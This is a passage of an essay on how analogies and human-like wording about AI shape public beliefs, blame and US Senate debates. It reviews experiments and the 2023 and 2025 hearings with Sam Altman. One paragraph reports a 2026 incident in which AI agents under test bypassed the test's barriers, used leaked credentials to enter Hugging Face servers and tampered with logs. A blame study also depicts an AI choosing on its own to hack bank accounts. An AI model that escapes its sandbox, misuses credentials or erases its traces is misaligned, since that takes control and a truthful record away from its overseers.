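For faith in safety testing, this effect was about −0.03 points on a five-point scale. For AI's impact on society it was about +0.03.

### Evidence for no effect

A conventional significance test could say only that differences this small might be due to chance. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can also count as evidence that there is no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

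BF₀₁ = P(results | no effect) / P(results | some effect)

Multiplying the prior odds of "no effect" by this number gives the updated odds. For faith in safety testing, BF₀₁ was 7.96, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour "no effect" by about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

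When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found moderate but not strong evidence that the wording made no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes. The Bayes factors were 6.7 for the user's responsibility, 6.4 for the developer's and 7.3 for the AI's. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

These numbers depend on how large a real effect is assumed to be. Hou and colleagues assumed it would typically be about an eighth of the width of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. They repeated the analysis for each technology with other assumptions and describe the results as generally consistent. But for the articles about language models, halving the assumed size cut the number of outcomes with moderate evidence of no effect from seven to two. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against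 a large immediate effect of human-like wording, but much weaker evidence against a small one. It could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, like the one in the later crime experiments.

### What the alarming articles changed

The 97 people who read the alarming articles did change some of their opinions. Their faith in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, and their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40. Both changes were more than ten times as large as the effect of the wording. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were 37 and about 147,000, respectively.

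The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, so the fall of 0.32 could partly reflect harder questions. However, the other groups answered the same two sets of questions, and their faith in testing rose slightly. The question about society was the same both times.

The alarming articles did not seem to change how much responsibility people assigned to users or developers. The evidence favoured no change for either group, but was inconclusive for the AI's own responsibility. People can apparently become much more worried about AI without changing their minds about who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake.

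Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. Steen and colleagues found something similar about crime. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against style, because the researchers chose neutral articles for the wording test and alarming ones for the other test. The results for the alarming articles also show that a text can influence people, but don't identify which part of it did.

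The researchers state several limits. All participants lived in the United States and spoke English as a first language, and people who take online surveys are not typical of the public in age or education. Some questions always came in the same order. Above all, each person read for one session, whereas the public sees or hears phrases such as "the AI thinks" every day for years. Small effects could add up, or matter because so many people are exposed to such phrases. Small effects are also to be expected in this group because almost nine in ten had used a chatbot and so had their own experience to go by.

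### Trust in two invented products

An earlier experiment found a similar result for trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI systems, using human-like wording for some readers but not others. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust the systems. The combination of product type and type of human trait seemed to matter more.

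One of the researchers was Emily Bender, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper and has criticised human-like language about AI for years. The result doesn't help her case, so there is less reason to suspect that the team's expectations influenced it. The researchers suggest that "anthropomorphism" covers several things, which may affect different groups differently. Saying that a system "remembers" a customer or "cares" about her gives it a human trait, but only "cares" suggests good intentions. Dorsch and Deroy's experiment on cars is consistent with this, since the word "trustworthy" increased trust in the AI's intentions.

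### From human-like wording to named analogies

These experiments provide limited evidence about the effects of calling AI "autocomplete" or an "intern". Changing "the model answers" to "the model outputs an answer" makes the model sound slightly less human, but doesn't compare it to anything. "Intern" also implies beginners' mistakes and a need for supervision, and neither version of Hou's articles implied anything so specific. An analogy like this affects the content of a description more than its style, so it could have a larger effect than human-like wording. Neither Hou's team nor Inie's tested that.

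The IIHS survey about "Autopilot" tested a named comparison, but many respondents had already heard of the product. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI agent. A person secretly wrote its replies without knowing how the researchers had described the agent to the user. Some users had heard it compared to someone of low competence, such as a toddler, and others to someone of high competence, such as a professional. The quality of the help was the same, but people who had heard the low-competence comparison rated the agent better and were more willing to keep using it. In a further study, people who had not yet tried an agent were more attracted to the ones that sounded competent.

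The likely explanation is that people judged the agent against what they had been led to expect. If so, a company that calls its chatbot an expert may attract more customers at first but disappoint more of them later. The experiment measured satisfaction rather than beliefs about errors, so it doesn't show whether people would check an "intern" more carefully than an "expert". To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to be told that a chatbot is like autocomplete, an intern or an expert, or to be given no comparison. They could then ask participants how many answers in 100 they expect to be wrong, whether anyone could fix the errors and who should pay for them. They could also count how often participants check the chatbot's answers.

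### Beliefs about control and blame

One way an analogy could affect blame is by changing who people think was in control. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the facts of a story rather than its wording. In each version an AI system hacked into bank accounts. In one, the user had told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user had only told it to make money, and the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI chose both the goal and the method. About 160 people rated how much blame each deserved, from 0 to 100:

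| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Letting the AI choose the method reversed the order of blame, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. People then held the user less responsible for causing the harm, but they did not hold the AI less responsible.

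These differences are far larger than any that Hou and colleagues found from changes in wording. They suggest that calling an AI a "tool" or a "colleague" could change how people assign blame, if the word changed how much freedom they believed the AI had. That the word would change this belief is still a guess, because Carro and Lagnado told people exactly who had decided what, while someone who hears only that a company uses an "AI colleague" has to infer it.

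*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two earlier experiments, each with 200 people, that described decisions about whether to grant defendants bail. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same decision, but they were less inclined to give the AI responsibility in advance, for instance for protecting the defendant's rights.

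### The chatbot's own wording

An analogy describes a chatbot in general, but users also judge each answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared how often a language model's answers were correct, the confidence implied by the model's internal probabilities, and how confident people were in the answers after reading them and the model's explanations.

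The researchers measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose people are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in 40 others, of which 55% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

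People's error was much larger than the models' on both multiple-choice questions and short written answers. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people often felt sure of answers that were much less likely to be right than they thought. The models were somewhat overconfident here too, but their internal probabilities still contained information about doubtful answers that the standard explanations left out. Longer explanations made people more confident even when they were no more accurate.

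Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to express more or less certainty, depending on the model's internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The exact error rates are out of date because the models have since improved, but the results show that wording can change beliefs about reliability when it carries information about a particular answer.

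An analogy for chatbots in general can't tell people which answers to doubt. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets 80 of 100 fever syrup doses right, and a father using it is 95% sure of every answer. If someone persuades him that the chatbot is like an intern, he might become 80% sure of every answer. His calibration error would fall from 15 points to zero, but he still wouldn't know which 20 doses were wrong. If the chatbot expressed doubt mostly about those 20, he would have a better idea of when to call the pharmacist.

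## What influence on lawmakers can be shown

Lawmakers often compare AI to something familiar, but a comparison in a speech may have had no effect on the speaker's vote. Suppose a legislator hears a pharmacy's chatbot compared to an intern, and later writes a bill requiring a pharmacist to check every dose the chatbot recommends. The analogy influenced her if it gave her the idea. If she already wanted the bill and only used the comparison to explain it, the analogy did not influence her decision. If a pharmacists' association supplied the comparison to win support for the bill, it was advocacy, which may or may not have changed anyone's mind.

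### A test for influence

An analogy probably influenced a decision if it meets four conditions:

- It came first. The lawmaker met the analogy before settling on a policy.
- The people who made the decision relied on it. They gave it as a reason in a speech, a report or a private memo.
- It favoured one option. If supporters and opponents of a bill can both use the same comparison, it explains neither side's choice.
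- Interests and evidence don't explain the choice as well. A senator who has opposed regulation for 20 years doesn't need an analogy to oppose it again.

A lawmaker's use of an analogy is weak evidence by itself that the analogy influenced them, because lawmakers who already agreed with its conclusion quote it too. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of lawmakers persuaded by an analogy would mention it in a speech, as would 60% of those who already held the same view. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing a lawmaker mention the analogy should raise the estimated chance of influence from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The chance can't rise far unless lawmakers who already agreed seldom mention the analogy.

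Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* is an example of advocacy. It uses the printing press, the railway and the telegraph to argue that governments should regulate AI's effects on people rather than the technology, because regulating the technology would be "like regulating the wind". It says that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety but not tracks and switches. That history is selective, since Congress capped the pressure in steamboat boilers in 1852 and required air brakes and automatic couplers on trains in 1893. The essay discloses that Microsoft supports the programme that published it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask who chose the examples.

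### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. The official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), records the order in which people spoke, so it can help show whether a comparison or a policy came first.

Senator Josh Hawley asked in his opening remarks whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". Altman answered in his opening statement, "We think it can be a printing press moment." He then proposed that the government consider licensing and testing AI models above a certain level of capability. This proposal fits the atom bomb comparison much better than the printing press one, because defenders of a free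 press have usually opposed licences to print.

Later in the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham referred back to Hawley and said that nuclear power might help with climate change even though the bomb had put a cloud over humanity. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes. Near the end, Senator Peter Welch repeated the argument, "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license", and Altman called it "a great analogy".

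The reactor comparison meets the second condition, since two senators gave it as a reason. But the timing counts against its influence. Altman had proposed licences before anyone mentioned a reactor, and he told Graham that OpenAI had "been calling for this". Welch had introduced a bill to create a digital regulator the year before. Graham is the most likely case of influence, because he had made no opening statement and built his argument on Hawley's remark about the bomb. But he also described agencies as one of three time-tested ways to protect consumers from any product, so he might have reached the same conclusion without that remark.

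The nuclear comparison did not lead everyone to support licences. Senator Dick Durbin set it aside because the government had been involved in nuclear research from the start, whereas private companies were developing AI. Hawley, who had brought up the bomb, distrusted agencies because the industries they regulate tend to capture them. He asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" His office's account of the hearing that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), put elections and company liability in its headline.

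The speakers offered many other comparisons, usually with the policy that each preferred:

| Speaker | Comparison | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Graham | Nuclear power plant | An agency that grants licences and can take them away |
| Marcus | New medicine | A safety review before wide release |
| Senator Cory Booker | Car | A specialised agency as well as existing regulators |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Packaged food | Independent tests and something like nutrition labels |
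| Montgomery | Tool | Rules for risky uses, not for the technology |

The same word could support opposite conclusions. Montgomery called AI "just a tool" and argued against a new agency, while Altman called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and wanted one. Witnesses also offered the bodies that regulate medicines and monitor nuclear programmes as models, but Blumenthal listed failures at both and warned that regulators succeed only if they have enough money and scientific expertise.

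In his written testimony, quoted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing. May 15, 20223*, Altman also made a comparison that concerns reliability more directly, likening language models to "auto-complete functions on modern smartphones" on a much larger and more complex scale. No senator discussed this comparison during the hearing. Senator Alex Padilla mentioned autocorrect and suggested replies, but as examples of the AI people already had on their phones.

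### The lesson of social media

Comparisons with social media are more likely to have influenced lawmakers than comparisons with the atom bomb. Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons and Booker all said that Congress had acted too late or made mistakes with social media and should do better with AI. Several of them gave this comparison as their main reason for acting early. A month later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to deny generative AI Section 230 protection.

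Blumenthal told the hearing that he had advocated abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier, so his opposition to it did not depend on a comparison with AI. The social media example is evidence as well as analogy, because a senator who has watched Congress fail to pass a privacy law for a decade has learned something about Congress, however much chatbots differ from Facebook. The comparison may have made these senators feel more urgency, but it did not lead to a law, and Congress had not created a licensing agency by the time Altman next testified.

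### Altman's reversal in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing of the Commerce Committee, chaired by Senator Ted Cruz. Cruz preferred to compare AI with the early internet. In the transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he argues that the United States prospered because it regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, while Europe fell behind. He announced a coming bill for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can try out products under looser rules, and said he had modelled it on the approach of Congress and President Clinton.

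Cruz supported the comparison by saying that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributed virtually all of the difference to technology and the shale revolution, but light internet regulation cannot explain the growth of oil and gas drilling.

The same history can also be used to argue for the opposite policy. Cruz praised the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which included Section 230, for deregulating. Two years before Cruz's remarks, Durbin had described Section 230's protection for online platforms as a mistake he did not want to repeat. Whether the 1990s internet supports light regulation therefore depends on which of its results people think matter most.

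The timing is also evidence against influence. The Senate Commerce Committee had already announced, in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), that the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. For months, Cruz had opposed the Biden administration's rule on exporting AI chips. He also named two large data centre projects in his home state of Texas among the benefits of the new approach. His general position has simpler explanations than the internet comparison, though the comparison may have shaped the details of his bill.

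Cruz's comparison evidently affected what Altman said to the committee, but that doesn't show that it affected the policies he wanted. Altman said that Cruz's remarks had inspired him to depart from his script, and he described himself as "a child of the Internet revolution" who had learned to program in an attic in St. Louis. But his prepared statement, which he had written before he heard Cruz speak, already contained requests for chips, energy and data centres, and none for licences.

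Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, reports that Altman now says it would be disastrous to require government approval before a model's release. Wildeford's plausible guess is that business interests and the political mood explain the change. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025), the reporter Sharon Goldman noted that half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left by the previous summer, and that almost a fifth of the company now worked in sales. She also found hardly any mention of safety in Altman's testimony, though his written statement included a short passage on it.

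Altman held roughly the same belief about how people cope with unreliable answers when he asked for licences and when he opposed them. In 2023 he told Blumenthal that users were "pretty sophisticated" about where a model was likely to make mistakes. In 2025, according to Goldman, he reassured Senator Amy Klobuchar that "users are smart".

Klobuchar's remarks at the two hearings show that a lawmaker can understand a problem with AI without knowing the usual word for it, and that judging understanding by vocabulary can mislead. Goldman reports that she said in 2025 that she had never heard of AI "hallucinations". But in 2023 she had told Altman that ChatGPT, asked where voters should go to avoid long lines at a church in Minnesota, had invented an address at 1234 Elm Street.

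In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needs NIST, the standards institute, to help develop technical standards, which she compared to standards for electricity. The heads of AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft said yes. Altman said he didn't think so, though it could be helpful. Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

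### What studies of policy language measure

Transcripts show what lawmakers said but rarely why they decided as they did. Researchers who study political language have tried to find more systematic ways to analyze what was said. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) took 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database and split each one in two, so that "argument is war" became "argument" and "war". He grouped similar images, such as war, attacking and invading a territory, and compared his groups with those in 82 earlier studies. This produced a list of 49 frames, including war, machines, families and journeys.

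Stone argues that calling AI development a race can encourage speed over care and hide what happens after the finish line. But he also notes that races have rules, so the comparison could encourage developers to obey them. If so, the word doesn't clearly favour one policy. It is also partly literal, since companies and countries do compete, and a senator who says "race" may be describing that competition rather than misunderstanding it.

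Stone's list gives researchers shared names for the metaphors they find, but he does not measure whether metaphors affect lawmakers. He also leaves it to later research to test whether different people would classify the same metaphors the same way. He calls metaphors "highly persuasive", partly because of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's experiments, but the later crime experiments found an effect of only a few percentage points.

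The European Parliament's short briefing *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) warns that AI metaphors emphasise competition at the expense of cooperation, and asks whether new ones could help people describe more ambitious goals for AI. It shows that parliamentary researchers were worried about metaphors before ChatGPT existed, but not that a metaphor changed any member's vote.

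A researcher could use Stone's categories to count comparisons in thousands of hearings, perhaps with language models, as he suggests. The counts would show which analogies spread and which parties prefer them. For better evidence of causes, the researcher could check whether individual lawmakers changed their positions after first encountering an analogy, or look for the analogy in their staff's early drafts.

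An experiment would be better still, but there are too few members of Congress for it. The crime experiments and Hou and colleagues' test of human-like wording used students and members of the public. If the effect on lawmakers were as large as in the last crime experiment, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it would be about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

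With that experiment's results for its two groups, p₁ = 0.61 and p₂ = 0.53, each group would need about 600 people. The total of 1,200 is more than twice the 535 voting members of Congress. Researchers could instead recruit legislative staff or some of the more than 7,000 American state legislators, and randomly vary the analogy used in a briefing on AI liability. Until someone does, nobody can tell from a handful of hearings whether analogies have a large effect on lawmakers or none.

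### The case for changing the language

In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that people should call advanced AI "super intelligence", and that whoever wins it "wins". A week later, Sinha argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that such names distort how people understand the technology and "derail legal and policy frameworks". The name "artificial intelligence" was itself partly a branding decision. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop, largely to distinguish his project from the rival field of cybernetics.

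Sinha also objects to the language of escape and rebellion, such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency", in news reports of a 2026 incident in which AI agents under test got into the servers of the software company Hugging Face. He says instead that the agents bypassed the barriers around the test, used leaked credentials and tampered with logs. A regulator can learn more from this description because it shows which safeguards failed. It is still almost as alarming, which suggests that much of the alarm came from the facts.

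The four conditions make Trump's new name a poor example of a word that changed a policy. He had already described AI as a contest that someone would win, and he substituted the new term in the same sentence. The name could still influence people who hear it later.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) list replacements for anthropomorphic terms. They want people to describe what a system does, say who is using it, and avoid words that suggest thought or feeling. "Speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription", a "chatbot" becomes a "conversation simulator", and "artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation". They admit that some replacements are clunky, but think it may be good if this makes people pause to think.

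Some of these terms are clearer than the originals. A hospital can tell from "automatic transcription" what it is buying. Other terms lose information. Bender and Inie would replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", but that could also mean a correct answer in a rude tone, and a father who asks about fever syrup needs to know that the danger is a false answer. They would call an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", and they welcome the ugly acronym. "Unverified" would be wrong for an agent that somebody had tested, so this name is also a form of persuasion.

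The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, links the way people describe chatbots to legislation. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that talking about chatbots as if they were human draws attention away from the companies that make them. They would write that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs", not that it changed its mind. They recommend treating chatbots as products, and promote EPIC's model bill, which would make developers liable for the harm their chatbots cause.

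New Jersey's chatbot bill follows a model law based on the same idea, that chatbots are "products, not people." Of these proposals, it comes closest to linking wording to legislation, but advocates wrote the slogan and the legal text together. A legislator could support the bill because the slogan persuaded her, or because parents had told her about the deaths of their children.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also say that AI is much less capable than its makers claim. The mathematical results of late 2026 have made that argument outdated, but the case for naming the responsible company doesn't depend on it, because a court can hold a developer liable even for a very capable product.

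### Why new words may change little

Analogies are hard to avoid. "Product", "tool" and "simulator" all compare AI with something older, and courts depend on such comparisons. Someone who stopped calling a chatbot an assistant would still have to decide whether its dosing advice was more like a pharmacist's or a leaflet's, because different rules apply to each.

Better wording would also not change the interests and events that affect policy. OpenAI would still have wanted more data centres in 2025 whatever its chief executive called AI. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law after the *Moselle* exploded, and Sinha himself attributes the surge of concern in September 2026 to the Hugging Face incident and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made no detectable difference to readers' opinions, which is another reason to expect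 little from changing verbs alone.

Wording could still matter despite these objections. An incident can put AI on the agenda without determining what lawmakers do about it, and a comparison with nuclear reactors or the early internet could then affect which options they consider. Companies and other interested parties may also exert their influence by promoting analogies that suit them.

### Using analogies better

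Descriptions of what a system does are most useful in the text of a law. In 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a statute should define the systems it covered. Altman said a threshold for computing power would be easiest, but he would prefer to list capabilities, such as helping someone create new biological agents. A definition based on capabilities doesn't need an analogy to the bomb or the printing press, and officials can test whether a system meets it. For a pharmacy, a law could cover any software that recommends a dose to a patient. A parent would understand that at once, whereas the term "probabilistic automation" wouldn't help them judge whether to trust the answer.

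Presenting several analogies at once may stop people from taking any single one too literally. A committee considering medical chatbots could hear that they are like interns, whose work should be checked, and like medicines, which should be tested before release. But the 2023 hearing had so many comparisons that most speakers could find one to suit a policy they already favoured. Several analogies help only if each is used to answer a stated question, such as who should check a dose or who should pay if it is wrong.

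Saying where a comparison fails is probably the most useful habit, and it takes only one sentence. When Graham compared social media companies with a billboard owner who displays someone else's slander, Marcus replied that there is a fundamental distinction between "reproducing content and generating content". That distinction may determine whether Section 230 applies. Altman's objection that AI "is not social media" was less helpful at first, but he then explained that a person uses ChatGPT alone and that its text spreads only if somebody posts it elsewhere. This gave Klobuchar a specific argument to answer, and she replied that other platforms would spread false election information too.

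Advocates have little reason to point out the weakness in their own analogy, so a committee chair would have to ask. A witness who compares AI to a nuclear reactor could explain that engineers can estimate how often a reactor design will have a serious accident, but nobody can yet do the same for a general-purpose language model. The chair could ask a witness who prefers to compare AI to the early internet whether Section 230 contributed to the internet's success.
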